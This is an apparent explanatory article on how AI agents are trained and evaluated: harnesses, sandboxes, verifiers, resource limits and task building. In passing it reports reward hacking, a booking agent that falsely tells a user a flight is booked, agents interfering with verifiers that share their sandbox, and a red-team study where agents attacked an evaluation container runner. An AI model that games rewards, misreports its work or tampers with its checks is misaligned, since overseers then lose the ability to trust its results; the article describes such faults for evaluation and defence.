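# Training environments, evaluation harnesses and feedback loops for AI agents

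## What an agent system is made of

An AI agent is a language model placed inside software that lets it act. By itself, a language model only takes in text and produces text. To let it repair a program or book a flight, the software turns some of that text into commands, runs them, and returns the results to the model as more text. It repeats this until the task is finished or the budget runs out. Most developers also add a check that scores the result, and they use the score to measure the agent or train it.

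The software around the model is called the harness, or scaffold. It assembles the model's input text, runs its tool calls, handles errors and determines when to stop. The model and harness together make up the agent, so any test of an agent tests both, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states. The environment consists of the files, programs, websites or simulated applications the agent acts on, and the rules by which actions change them. The actions usually run in a sandbox, which is an isolated container or virtual machine.

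A task consists of an instruction, a starting state of the environment and a way to judge the outcome. The verifier, or grader, judges the outcome and may be a test suite, some other program, a second model or a person. For training, developers turn its verdict into a number, the reward. A rollout, also called a trial, trajectory or episode, is one complete attempt at a task, including all actions and observations. The pass rate is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, and pass@1 is the expected share of tasks solved when the agent gets one attempt at each.

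Early language models needed little of this. Researchers tested them on fixed question sets such as GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), where the model answers once and a script compares the answer with a key. Interactive worlds came from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and were mostly physics engines and games. In TextWorld, a 2018 text game used as the worked example in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the player types "go south" and reads that a garden lies ahead. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) observes that such simulators have predefined states and moves, whereas present-day environments leave the action open-ended, so a language model can write any command. SWE-bench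 introduced tasks from real software in 2023. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it took resolved bug reports from 12 open-source Python repositories and ran tests on the model's repairs, and a cleaned set of 500 tasks, SWE-bench Verified, followed in August 2024. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment startups, date the current wave of training to OpenAI's o1 model, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Training has since grown much larger. In Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), each training step uses 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 rollouts.

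### One bug, from report to verdict

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) describes training an agent on bug reports from public Python projects and reproduces one of the tasks. The task concerns DeepChem, a library for machine learning in chemistry that stores large data sets on disk in pieces called shards. A user had created a data set of ten rows, deleted the first row, and written the shorter version back with `set_shard`. When the user then checked the size with `get_shape`, it was still ten instead of nine.

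The task supplies a snapshot of the repository from before the repair, which is the starting state, and the user's bug report, which is the instruction. A sandbox starts with the snapshot inside. The harness then writes the model's first input, which is a long set of standing instructions describing the tools and the required reply format, followed by the bug report. The tools are ordinary shell commands, a few special commands for opening, searching and editing files, and `submit`.

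An attempt might begin with the model replying with some reasoning and exactly one command, such as a search for `set_shard`. The harness extracts the command, runs it in the sandbox's shell, and returns the output to the model as an observation. The model then opens the file that contains the function. It writes a short script that repeats the user's steps (the standing instruction recommends this as a first move), runs it, and gets ten again. It edits the function, reruns the script, gets nine, and perhaps runs the project's existing tests too. This order isn't required, and real rollouts contain wrong turns. Finally, the model issues `submit` and the harness ends the episode. If the model never submits, the episode ends at a turn limit, which was 40 turns in the first stage of training by Golubev and colleagues and 80 in the second.

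The format of a model's replies can strongly affect how well the agent performs. If the model writes two commands at once, or none that the harness can extract, it gets an error message and the repository stays unchanged. Before training, the model in this study (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) solved only about 11% of SWE-bench Verified. Golubev and colleagues attributed this mainly to poor instruction following, which produced malformed commands.

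Then comes the verifier. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, set out the usual procedure. A program collects the agent's changes with `git diff`, applies them to the original repository and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the buggy code and should pass after the repair. Pass-to-pass tests guard functions that worked already. In SWE-bench the model sees neither group. Write *p̂* for the agent's patch, *C′* for the repository after the patch, *U* for all the tests, and *V(C′, u)* for a function that equals 1 when test *u* passes and 0 when it fails. Then

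Resolved(*p̂*) = 1 if Σ *V(C′, u)* over all *u* in *U* equals |*U*|, and 0 otherwise.

A single failed test therefore gives the same score as no repair. The DeepChem task has no pass-to-pass tests and only one fail-to-pass test, a 21-line file that repeats the user's steps and checks for nine rows. The project's own fix adds one line, but an agent's patch can look completely different and still score 1. A patch that repairs `get_shape` but breaks something elsewhere in the library can also score 1, because none of the task's tests would catch the new bug.

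### The same loop in symbols

Researchers usually describe this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model of decision-making for cases where the decision-maker sees only part of the situation. The letters vary from paper to paper. Golubev and colleagues use these:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the DeepChem task |
|---|---|---|
| *z* | Hidden state | Everything in the sandbox: file system, source code, running processes |
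| *a* | Action | One command, such as the edit to the faulty function |
| *T(z′ ∣ z, a)* | Transition: the probability that action *a* turns state *z* into *z′* | The computer executes the command and the files change |
| *O(o ∣ z′)* | Probability of observation *o* in the new state | Printed output, error messages and exit codes; the first observation is the bug report |
| *R(z, a)* | Reward | 0 at every step before the last, then 1 if the tests pass |
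| *γ* | Discount factor: how much later rewards count | Irrelevant here, since only one reward ever arrives |

The state is hidden because the model never sees the whole disk, only what its commands print. It has to choose its next action from the history *h_t* = (*o₀, a₀, o₁, …, a_{t−1}, o_t*). The rule that assigns a probability to each possible action is the policy, *π_θ(a_t ∣ h_t)*, where *θ* stands for the model's weights. An action is itself a string of tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time, so its probability is a product over tokens:

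*π_θ(a_t ∣ h_t)* = ∏_k *π_θ(a_{t,k} ∣ h_t, a_{t,<k})*.

Training adjusts the weights to raise the expected total reward. A question from a fixed set is the simplest case of an agent task, with one action and no feedback along the way.

The reward used in training can differ from the test verdict. Golubev and colleagues subtract a penalty from the tests' 0 or 1 once a rollout reaches 10 turns, and the penalty grows linearly up to the turn limit. With a limit of 40 turns, a correct repair that takes 25 turns gets a reward of 0.5.

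The state can also be defined more or less broadly. *ProgAgent* (2026) includes the interaction history along with the files and databases, so that the verifier's score can depend on both. The history and the stored data still need separate treatment because, as in Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may tell the user that the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation.

The formalism has no symbol for the harness, although the harness determines which strings count as actions and how much of the history reaches the model. Two harnesses around the same repository therefore arguably create two different decision problems.

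Software can implement this scheme with a few function calls. OpenEnv, an open-source interface described in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), has `reset()` to start an episode, `step()` to submit an action and `state()` to query the current state. Results include an observation, a numeric reward and a flag marking the end of the episode.

### Loose words

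People use "environment" and "scaffold" in different ways. In traditional reinforcement learning, the environment includes the reward function and the range of starting states, and a task is just one starting state. Barber and Denain note this usage but keep the grader with the task. In Prime Intellect's *Verifiers*, a software library for building environments, an environment includes the tasks, the harness and the reward function. The company's July 2026 rewrite, *verifiers v1*, splits the environment into a taskset, a harness and a runtime (where the rollout happens), so that developers can run any taskset under any compatible harness.

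"Scaffold" generally means the harness, but "harness" also has more than one meaning. Anthropic distinguishes the agent harness from the evaluation harness, which is the infrastructure that runs an agent on many tasks, grades the attempts and aggregates the results. "Evaluation pipeline" is a less confusing name for the latter. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts sandboxes, validators and permission boundaries as parts of the harness, which leaves little of the agent system outside it.

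The definition matters when people count environments. *EnvSched* (2026) lists recent training collections of 85 environments with 953 tasks, 191 environments with about 7,000 scenarios, and 1,000 environments. These figures are comparable only if each team meant the same thing by "environment". Song and colleagues, for example, used 6,542 tasks from SWE-rebench, each with its own container image, and 14,103 tasks from SWE-smith, which share 114 images. The SWE-rebench set is about 57 times as large if images are counted, but less than half the size if tasks are counted. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the problem by counting tasks, environment instances and rollouts separately.

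### Three uses of one environment

The same environment, with its tasks and verifier, can be used for reinforcement learning, for evaluation, and for producing example solutions. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts each task several times, and training makes the behaviour of the better attempts more likely. Evaluation uses the attempts to measure a pass rate without changing the model. Developers can also keep the successful attempts as example solutions and train a model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. This needs only one good attempt per task, whereas reinforcement learning needs attempts that differ in score. Reinforcement learning is the main use in the market Barber and Denain describe. One startup employee guessed that requests for it were perhaps 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks.

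Golubev and colleagues did all three with SWE-rebench, a public collection of 21,336 tasks that they filtered down to 7,249. They ran the untrained model ten times on each selected task and kept the 6,548 rollouts whose patches passed, about 9% of the total. Fine-tuning on these rollouts raised pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified from 11% to 20%, and reinforcement learning, again with ten rollouts per task, raised it to 39%. On SWE-rebench tasks held out from training, the agent solved 35% of those from May and just under 32% of those from June. The examples can also come from models other than the one being trained. Song and colleagues generated theirs with two other models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6.

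Training uses many more tasks than an evaluation needs. A single step of the Xiaomi run draws on three times as many tasks as SWE-bench Verified contains. For evaluations, Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 tasks, because early changes to an agent tend to have effects large enough to show up in a small sample.

Secrecy matters far more for evaluation tasks than for training tasks, since a test task loses its value once a model has learned the solution. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after finding that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. A training task can be public so long as the agent cannot look up the answer during the attempt. Song and colleagues disable `git log` and `git show` because a repository's history may contain the real fix.

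Errors in tasks also do different damage in training and evaluation. If a test rejects every correct solution, all training attempts at that task score zero, and a method that learns by comparing attempts with one another gets nothing from them. Golubev and colleagues drop such groups of attempts, so the loss is mostly computing time. In an evaluation, the same task still counts toward the total, so it lowers every score. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and judged 59.4% of them materially flawed. Those flawed problems, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark. If none of them can be passed fairly, the highest legitimate score is about 84%, compared with a best score at the time of 80.9%.

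Accepting bad work is probably the more serious verifier fault in training. It inflates scores in an evaluation, but in training it also reinforces whatever the agent did to get the score. This can lead to reward hacking, where the agent scores highly without accomplishing the intended task. Noise is a problem in both training and evaluation. To reduce it, Golubev and colleagues ran the tests 50 times and removed tasks whose results varied. An agent can also receive a zero reward for reasons unrelated to its work. In a project that trained a model to paint with code, rendering timeouts and unavailable scorers returned a reward of zero, as though the painting were bad, until the developer, Sergio Paniego, excluded those attempts from the training group.

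## Sandboxes: where agents act

The undeserved zeros in the painting project came from the machinery around the agent, much of which is the sandbox. The sandbox exists so that an agent can delete files or crash programs without harming anything outside it. But its operator also sets how much memory the agent has, how long it can work and which websites it can reach, and those settings change how many tasks the agent solves.

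### From image to deletion

A sandbox begins as an image, a stored file system with an operating system, programming tools, the libraries a task needs and usually the task's own files. Images consist of layers, and many images can share a layer, which saves a lot of storage when the collection is large. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. In one week in early 2026, the platform's containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 task workspaces, totaling 82.8 terabytes. DeepSeek keeps the operating system, the task's workspace and the agent's tools in separate layers and stacks them only when a sandbox starts. If all three were in one image, each new version of a tool would require rebuilding every image that contained it.

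To start a sandbox, the platform picks a machine with room, fetches the image and waits until the sandbox responds. Fetching is often the slow part. In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the sandbox service they run at Amazon. The median time to create a sandbox was 17.4 seconds when the machine had to download the image and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy. Huang and colleagues found that programs read only 4.2% to 13.3% of the data in a sample of images, so DeepSeek's machines load data from network storage when a program first reads it. In a test with 8,192 containers on ten machines, all tasks finished in about 35 minutes with this method, compared with more than an hour with full downloads.

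The image supplies most of the task's starting state. The platform adds what is specific to each run, including a user account, network rules, and limits on memory and lifetime. DeepSeek's platform can also save the disk of a running sandbox and start new sandboxes from the copy.

During the rollout, a small program inside the sandbox carries out the harness's commands. Amazon's version keeps one shell process open throughout, so a server started in the background is still running when the next command arrives. In the rollouts that Yan and colleagues sampled, sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their lifetime waiting for the model to generate its next action. This waiting frees the processor but not the memory, which still holds the running programs. DeepSeek's containers last a median of 17.4 minutes, and about one in a hundred lasts more than three hours.

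The task determines what the platform must keep at the end. For a bug repair, a patch is enough. For a server setup, the platform must keep the machine itself so the verifier can inspect it. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, describes shell checks of this kind that run against the final state of the container.

Then the platform deletes the sandbox or cleans it for another attempt. The commands `git reset` and `git clean` restore a repository but miss installed packages, files in home directories and leftover processes. Amazon's service can record these when a grading sandbox starts and compare them after each use. On SWE-bench Verified, only 8 of 64,199 such checks showed that a fresh sandbox was needed, compared with 23.7% on SWE-Gym, another set of Python repair tasks. Deletion can also fail. If a training job stops waiting for a slow sandbox request,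 the sandbox may still start, with nothing left to use or delete it. In one stress test, 5,904 of these unused sandboxes kept running until the whole job shut down.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container is a group of ordinary processes that can't see the rest of the machine because the operating system hides it. All containers on a machine share its kernel, the central part of the operating system. A virtual machine runs on simulated hardware with its own kernel, so if a program crashes that kernel, other virtual machines keep running. MicroVMs are virtual machines with only the essential features, so they start faster and use less memory.

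Agents have crashed the kernels they run on. Huang and colleagues describe one that searched every file on its system for some text, reached a special file that the kernel uses to report on memory, and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another was supposed to attack a separate target machine but ran the attack commands in its own container and crashed its own kernel. A kernel crash also stops every other container running on that kernel. DeepSeek runs its containers inside larger virtual machines, which adds a second barrier between them and the physical hardware.

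Each microVM runs a separate kernel, which uses extra memory, so fewer microVMs than containers fit on one machine. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on a single machine. Part of the difference arises because each microVM keeps its own copy of file data that the host already holds. When Huang and colleagues let microVMs share the host's copy, peak memory use fell by 40.2%.

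Start times vary even more, although the size of the gap depends on the work that follows. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, split the time that infrastructure adds to a rollout into

*T* = *T*_create + *T*_ready + Σ_i *T*_action,i + *T*_orchestration.

The first two terms occur once, the sum runs over the agent's actions, and the last term is the time taken by the software that manages the sandboxes. The paper compares a single container, a hosted sandbox, a container under Kubernetes (software that distributes containers over many machines) and a cloud virtual machine. For a trivial command, the slowest option took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest. When the job included cloning a repository, patching it and running tests, the gap between the cloud virtual machine and the hosted sandbox shrank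 to a factor of about 1.9. The hosted sandbox was fastest, but all five authors work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, so the ranking deserves some caution. The narrowing of the gap is less suspect, since a fixed delay is a smaller share of the total time in a longer job.

A full cloud machine is also a poor representative of virtual machines, some of which can start faster than containers. Yan and colleagues measured a start time of 0.08 seconds for CubeSandbox, which restores microVMs from saved snapshots, against 1.45 to 2.46 seconds for three container systems. However, the microVMs were smaller than the containers, and in one burst of 10,000 requests CubeSandbox delivered only 7,740 usable sandboxes. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they may have installed it poorly.

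Developers have chosen different kinds of sandbox. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on another model, describes running each task in its own microVM and using more than 100,000 sandboxes over training and evaluation. Amazon uses plain containers, in which the model's code runs with administrator rights, and Yan and colleagues don't claim that this protects against a malicious neighbour. Reflection began with gVisor, a program that takes over much of the kernel's work for a container. According to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a growing number of tasks used Linux functions that gVisor lacked or handled slightly wrongly. Some of these tasks belonged to important outside benchmarks, where such a fault can be mistaken for a failure of the agent. Reflection moved the affected tasks to microVMs.

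Stronger isolation doesn't prevent attacks through what the host deliberately shares. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, had AI agents build a container runner for evaluations and other AI agents attack it. The first version passed all 52 of its scripted escape tests but still had four serious weaknesses. Over seven versions, the attackers demonstrated nine such weaknesses. These were in the resource limits, the model server and the steps where the host handled files the agent had written, and none broke through the container's own isolation. The final version gives each job a fresh container with no network, 2 CPUs, 10 gigabytes of memory and caps on processes and disk space. Nguyen excluded attacks on the kernel from the start, so the exercise doesn't show whether a container's shared kernel is safe enough.

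### Agent, task and grader apart

The harness can run in a different place from the commands it sends. At Amazon, it runs outside the sandbox, with the trainer. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop by mouse and keyboard, uses one sandbox for the agent and another for the desktop. The agent's software can then affect the desktop only through the permitted actions, and the same agent can work with any of the benchmark's desktops. The system can also record the time spent on each side separately.

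DeepSeek separated the harness from the model for a different reason. Its GPU jobs often lose their machines to other work. The harness used to run inside the GPU job, so an interruption ended the agent's loop even though its sandbox survived. The training software then had to rebuild the rollout from a log of past commands. Since DeepSeek-V4.1, the harness and its tools have run in a sandbox outside the GPU job, next to a small container that manages them. After an interruption, the job reconnects and continues.

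Some developers also run grading outside the agent's sandbox. Reflection originally ran the verifier for its terminal tasks in the same sandbox as the agent, but separated the two because agents could interfere with the verifier. Amazon applies the agent's patch in a second sandbox made from the same image. Poolside, by contrast, describes one container that hosts both the agent's work and the verifier. Some tasks need additional containers. For example, if an agent has to query a database but must not be able to edit it directly, the database runs in its own container.

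### Guaranteed memory and the kill limit

Kubernetes and similar systems take two numbers for a container's memory, a guaranteed allocation that the system reserves and a hard limit at which it kills the container. If both are 2 gigabytes and a compiler briefly needs 2.1, the system kills the container, even if the machine has 100 gigabytes free, and the agent's attempt ends without a result. With a guarantee of 2 gigabytes and a limit of 6, the compiler finishes. A container that reaches its CPU limit only slows down.

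Setting the numbers equal does little harm when they are well above what a sandbox needs, but it wastes capacity. Amazon sets them equal, usually at 8 gigabytes, and in a sample of 198 sandboxes, average use was 1.9% of the memory requested. On one type of machine in Amazon's cluster, memory runs out at 21 sandboxes, although the processors could support 46.

*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents solve at a command line, did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability. The trouble came from how Anthropic's cluster applied the CPU and memory that Terminal-Bench recommends for each task. It used the recommended amount as both guarantee and limit, which left no headroom, whereas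 the leaderboard's sandbox provider lets a container exceed that amount for a while.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from the recommended amounts strictly enforced (1x) to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The infrastructure error rate fell with each increase in resources, from 5.8% at 1x to 2.1% at 3x and 0.5% without a cap. The drop from 1x to 3x was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Scores changed by just under 2 percentage points between 1x and 3x, which is within noise (p = 0.40), but were 6 points higher without a cap than at 1x (p < 0.01).

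Up to 3x, the extra memory kept attempts from being killed, but most of those attempts failed anyway, because the agent had hit the limit while exploring and was not close to a correct solution. Beyond 3x, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt that avoided an error had succeeded, more than 2 points of the increase would remain unexplained. Unless they are noise, those points must come from attempts that had previously run to the end and failed, and now succeeded because the agent had enough memory for steps such as installing large packages or running demanding tests.

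For example, one task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models first install the usual Python packages for data analysis. This works with plenty of memory, but under tight limits the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which fits in the smaller sandbox. The task therefore rewards economy when memory is tight and good use of heavy tools when it is plentiful. Both are reasonable things to test, but a score means little unless the reader knows which one was tested.

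Anthropic repeated the comparison on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The smaller effect is consistent with SWE-bench's lighter tasks, but Anthropic reports no significance test for it. Other Anthropic models also scored higher with more resources, though the size of the effect varied. Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It advises benchmark designers to specify both a resource guarantee and a limit for each task, and to set the limit so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, that meant a limit of three times the recommended amount. Anthropic also suggests being skeptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the resource settings are known to match.

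### One benchmark, different machines

Developers' settings often don't match:

| Source | Tasks | Resources per sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 32 CPUs, 48 GB |
| Anthropic | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Six settings, from each task's recommended amount to no cap |
| Official leaderboard, as described by Anthropic | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Recommended amount, with temporary excess allowed |
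| *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* | SWE-bench Verified | 2 CPUs, 8 GB |
| Yan and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, for training | 2 CPUs, 8 GB |
| Huang and colleagues | Sample request for a repair task from the Sphinx project | 4 CPUs, 4 GB |
| Nguyen | Repair tasks from GitHub issues | 2 CPUs, 10 GB |

Resource settings look fairly uniform for the repair tasks but vary more for Terminal-Bench. Poolside gave every Terminal-Bench task 32 CPUs and 48 gigabytes because, it said, these tasks need more. It then compared its results with scores that other companies had published for their own models. Its larger model scored 45.8% and GLM-4.7 scored 41.0%. That 4.8-point gap may reflect a real difference between the models, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish one, since Anthropic gained 6 points by changing only the resources. Poolside warns that sandbox resources and the choice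 of harness can change results drastically.

Sometimes even the list of tasks differs. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when testing o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure difficulties. Epoch AI still rates the environment's effect as moderate compared with the harness's, and usually small unless the environment is broken or lets agents cheat. The small effect Anthropic measured on SWE-bench is consistent with that rating, but its Terminal-Bench result suggests that the rating holds less well for tasks that use a lot of the machine's resources.

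### Clocks, networks and neighbours

A time limit can make a run fail just because it is slow. In Poolside's training, a rollout that runs out of time gets a reward of zero, whatever the cause of the delay. Amazon's 120-second limit for starting a sandbox included the time to download the image, and in one check, nine of 280 tasks never got a verdict. Aggarwal and colleagues avoid part of this problem by starting the clock only when the agent receives its instruction and retrying infrastructure failures instead of scoring them.

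Desktop agents usually wait two to three seconds between an action and the next screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues cut this wait to between 2 and 28 milliseconds and found that tasks could take longer overall. At that speed, the screenshot can arrive before the application has reacted. In one case, GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" dialog, but the dialog was missing from the first screenshot and appeared only in a second one, taken 5.8 seconds later. The models had not trained on desktops that respond this quickly.

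Agents need network access to install packages, but open access also lets them look up a published solution or flood an outside service with requests. Blocking access can change the verdict on correct work. Yan and colleagues ran the 500 reference solutions of SWE-bench Verified under various conditions, and the verdict changed for 15 of them, including 11 that changed when the sandbox had no outbound access. An operator who forgets to declare the network setting can therefore give the same code different rewards.

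Most large platforms allow some destinations and block others. A sandbox on DeepSeek's platform may, for example, reach PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, but not npm, the one for JavaScript. Reflection redirects package requests to its own copies of the registries, which also protects runs from outside outages. Public registries limit how many requests they accept, and Poolside had to patch benchmark verifiers that hit these limits. Blocks are also worth testing. Amazon's engineers once checked six sandboxes labelled as having no outbound access and found that all six could reach the internet, because only a modified version of the software installed the block.

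Sandboxes on the same machine also slow one another down. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) reports that when 256 environments ran on one machine, each took longer to prepare because they competed for disk and processor. Spread over two machines, they took about as long to prepare as 128 on one. DeepSeek found that background work slowed time-critical tasks by 45.2% when they shared processor cores, and that special scheduling reduced the slowdown to 17.3%. The number of attempts run in parallel can therefore affect the score in an evaluation with time limits. Anthropic also noticed pass rates drifting with the time of day, probably because its model service answers more slowly under heavy traffic, but it has not measured the effect.

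### Thousands at once

An evaluation of 500 tasks can run on a few machines. Training needs far more machines, and needs them suddenly. A single DeepSeek job may request 32,000 sandboxes. One unit of the company's platform, with about 160 machines, serves about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day and up to 380,000 at once. Amazon's service created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for 122 training runs, a lower daily volume, but its demand was just as uneven. In one group of runs, requests averaged 1.8 per second but reached 132 in a single second when two runs started together.

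Under such bursts, shared services tend to reach their limits before processors do. Reflection spreads its sandboxes over more than 20 clusters because one Kubernetes control system can't create them fast enough. At Amazon, network addresses were a bottleneck. When Yan and colleagues let Kubernetes place 1,000 sandboxes by its default rules, as many as 65 landed on one machine, and 254 failed to get an address at the first attempt. The slowest 1% took 57 seconds or more to become ready. With at most three sandboxes on each machine, no address request failed and the figure fell to 8 seconds. They ran each arrangement only once.

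Slow sandboxes are called stragglers. In a burst of 10,000 requests, half the sandboxes on Amazon's service were usable after 116 seconds and the last one after 308. Training that compares a group of attempts at a task can't use the group until the slowest attempt is graded. Meanwhile, the GPUs that update the model may be idle. Asynchronous training reduces the waiting by updating the model on finished groups while other attempts continue.

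Even so, in three of Amazon's four groups of production runs, the GPUs that update the model spent 65% to 78% of each step waiting for data. Yan and colleagues traced 3,734 training steps to find which rollout ended each wait and what that rollout had been doing. Waiting for a sandbox to work in took at most 0.9% of step time. Waiting for a fresh grading sandbox took 4.5% to 6.8%, and running the tests took 8% to 11% with one test suite and 38% with two. Start-up delay was a small part of the idle time in this system, though faster starts could also free places for new rollouts, an effect the tracing doesn't capture.

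Starting sandboxes in advance had a similarly modest result. It cut the typical wait for a grading sandbox from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, but multiplied the processor time reserved for sandboxes by 2.46. Over three pairs of training runs, training steps were 8.7 seconds shorter on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.4 seconds shorter to 21 seconds longer. Amazon leaves the feature off by default.

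This doesn't contradict Graviet and colleagues, who calculate that the slowest of their four options would use 5,316 more worker-hours than the fastest over a million rollouts of 150 actions. They count hours on the machines that run the sandboxes, not on the GPUs. Over long rollouts, delays on each command add up to more than the start-up time. Yan and colleagues measured 2 milliseconds for an empty command on their own service and 203.5 on OpenSandbox, an open-source alternative. Over 150 actions, the difference adds about 30 seconds, several times what it takes to start a container from a cached image. Sandbox machines are cheap compared with GPUs, however. For three groups of runs, Yan and colleagues put the cost of the sandbox machines at 1.7% to 4% of the cost of the GPUs.

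Failures also come in clusters. In the fourth group of Amazon's runs, only 69.5% of recorded attempts to start a rollout got a sandbox, counting retries as new attempts. Twelve of the group's 39 runs were hit by an outage in the shared service that approves new containers. In the other 27, the rate was 99.7%.

GPU jobs also stop, leaving thousands of sandboxes holding memory while the model isn't running. DeepSeek's training software pauses these sandboxes. The platform freezes a container's processes and moves their memory to disk, and it saves a microVM as a snapshot before shutting it down. The next command resumes the sandbox, and the rollout continues from the same state.

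## Building tasks and environments

Training on the scale of DeepSeek's requires more tasks than people can write by hand, so developers increasingly have language models build them from real code changes, from copies of existing software or from scratch. Experts still write many of the tasks for evaluations. Both methods produce the same kind of package, and with either one, a task can look complete even though its verifier rejects work that the instruction allows or accepts work that the instruction doesn't allow.

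### Inside the package

In the format of Harbor, an open-source framework for running agents on tasks, a task is a folder with five parts. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, list the same parts for Terminal-Bench and document how they fail:

| Part | Contents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The goal in ordinary language | It omits a requirement that the tests enforce |
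| Environment | A recipe for the container image, plus input files | A package or web page changes after release |
| Reference solution | A script or answer known to be correct | It stops working when an outside service changes |
| Verifier | Tests that run after the agent stops | They reject work that satisfies the instruction |
| Resource settings | Limits on time, processors, memory and disk | The reference solution itself hits a limit |

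The agent sees the instruction and the environment, but not the reference solution or the verifier. The reference solution proves that the task is possible and gives developers something to run the verifier on. If the verifier rejects it, either the solution or the verifier is wrong. The reference solution doesn't have to be the only acceptable answer.

### Tasks written by people

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark based on professionals' own workflows, puts each task through five gates. The organisers recruit an expert, who describes a piece of work in a web form. A reviewer screens the description. An engineer then turns it into a working environment and does a dry run. If something is missing, the task goes back to the expert. Finally, a committee of experts checks that the result is reproducible and the scoring is sound.

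The easiest way to check a task is to run its reference solution. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual set of command-line tasks, and *SkillsBench* (2026), which measures how much written skill guides help agents, both require that solution to pass every test. *SkillsBench* also screens instructions for AI-written text, and its reviewers look at how agents perform on each task with and without the guides.

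A passing reference solution shows only that someone who knows the tests can do the task. In a blind solve, a second person gets exactly what the agent would get, attempts the task and submits the work to the verifier. This checks whether the instruction contains enough information for an outsider. If a competent person fails, the instruction probably leaves something out or the verifier is too strict. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a pass rate of zero may be infeasible, unless another annotator has solved it blind.

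The tests for the Terminal-Bench task `query-optimize` required the agent to leave the database file byte-for-byte identical, but the instruction omitted this requirement. An author's own solution can meet such a rule without anyone noticing the omission. A blind solve might have caught it, because an outsider could easily have altered the file and failed.

Reviewers reject many proposed tasks. *SkillsBench* accepted 87 of 400 submissions from 142 contributors, and *Terminal-Bench-LILT* rejected about a quarter of the tasks it reviewed. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), whose tasks take place in real business software, one expert looks for faults and a senior colleague decides whether to accept, revise or reject. Many tasks went through two or three rounds, and 45% of candidates were accepted. These rates reflect who submitted the tasks more than how strict the reviewers were, since an open call attracts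 weaker proposals than a hired team produces.

In *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, an AI agent drafts each task's requirements, reference answer and scoring rubric, and a person verifies them. Reviewers who had not worked on the task then examined a sample of 96 of these packages. They passed 84, flagged 10 and rejected 2, so one in eight still had a problem after a person had approved it.

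Even more thorough review misses some faults. Before releasing Terminal-Bench 2.0, its developers used human reviewers, AI auditors and deliberate attempts to cheat the tests. Buchanan and colleagues still found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. In 57% of the defective tasks, the verifier did not match the instruction; in 43%, something outside the task had changed since its release; and in 29%, the environment or its resources were inadequate. Some tasks had more than one fault. A review before release cannot catch later changes to a package, so Buchanan and colleagues argue for repeated checks. Rerunning the reference solution at intervals detects much of this drift.

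They also used AI agents to find tasks that might need repair. Of the tasks the agents flagged, 57% were eventually repaired, and these made up 71% of all repaired tasks. Both figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the agents' reports helped determine which tasks got repaired. Repairing the benchmark moved some agents by up to three places on the leaderboard but left the overall order almost unchanged.

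### Tasks from real code changes

Software projects already contain most of what a task needs. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and it often comes with a bug report, a fix and new tests. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, describe how a team at Alibaba turned pull requests into tasks on a large scale. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) outlines the same method, which has five steps:

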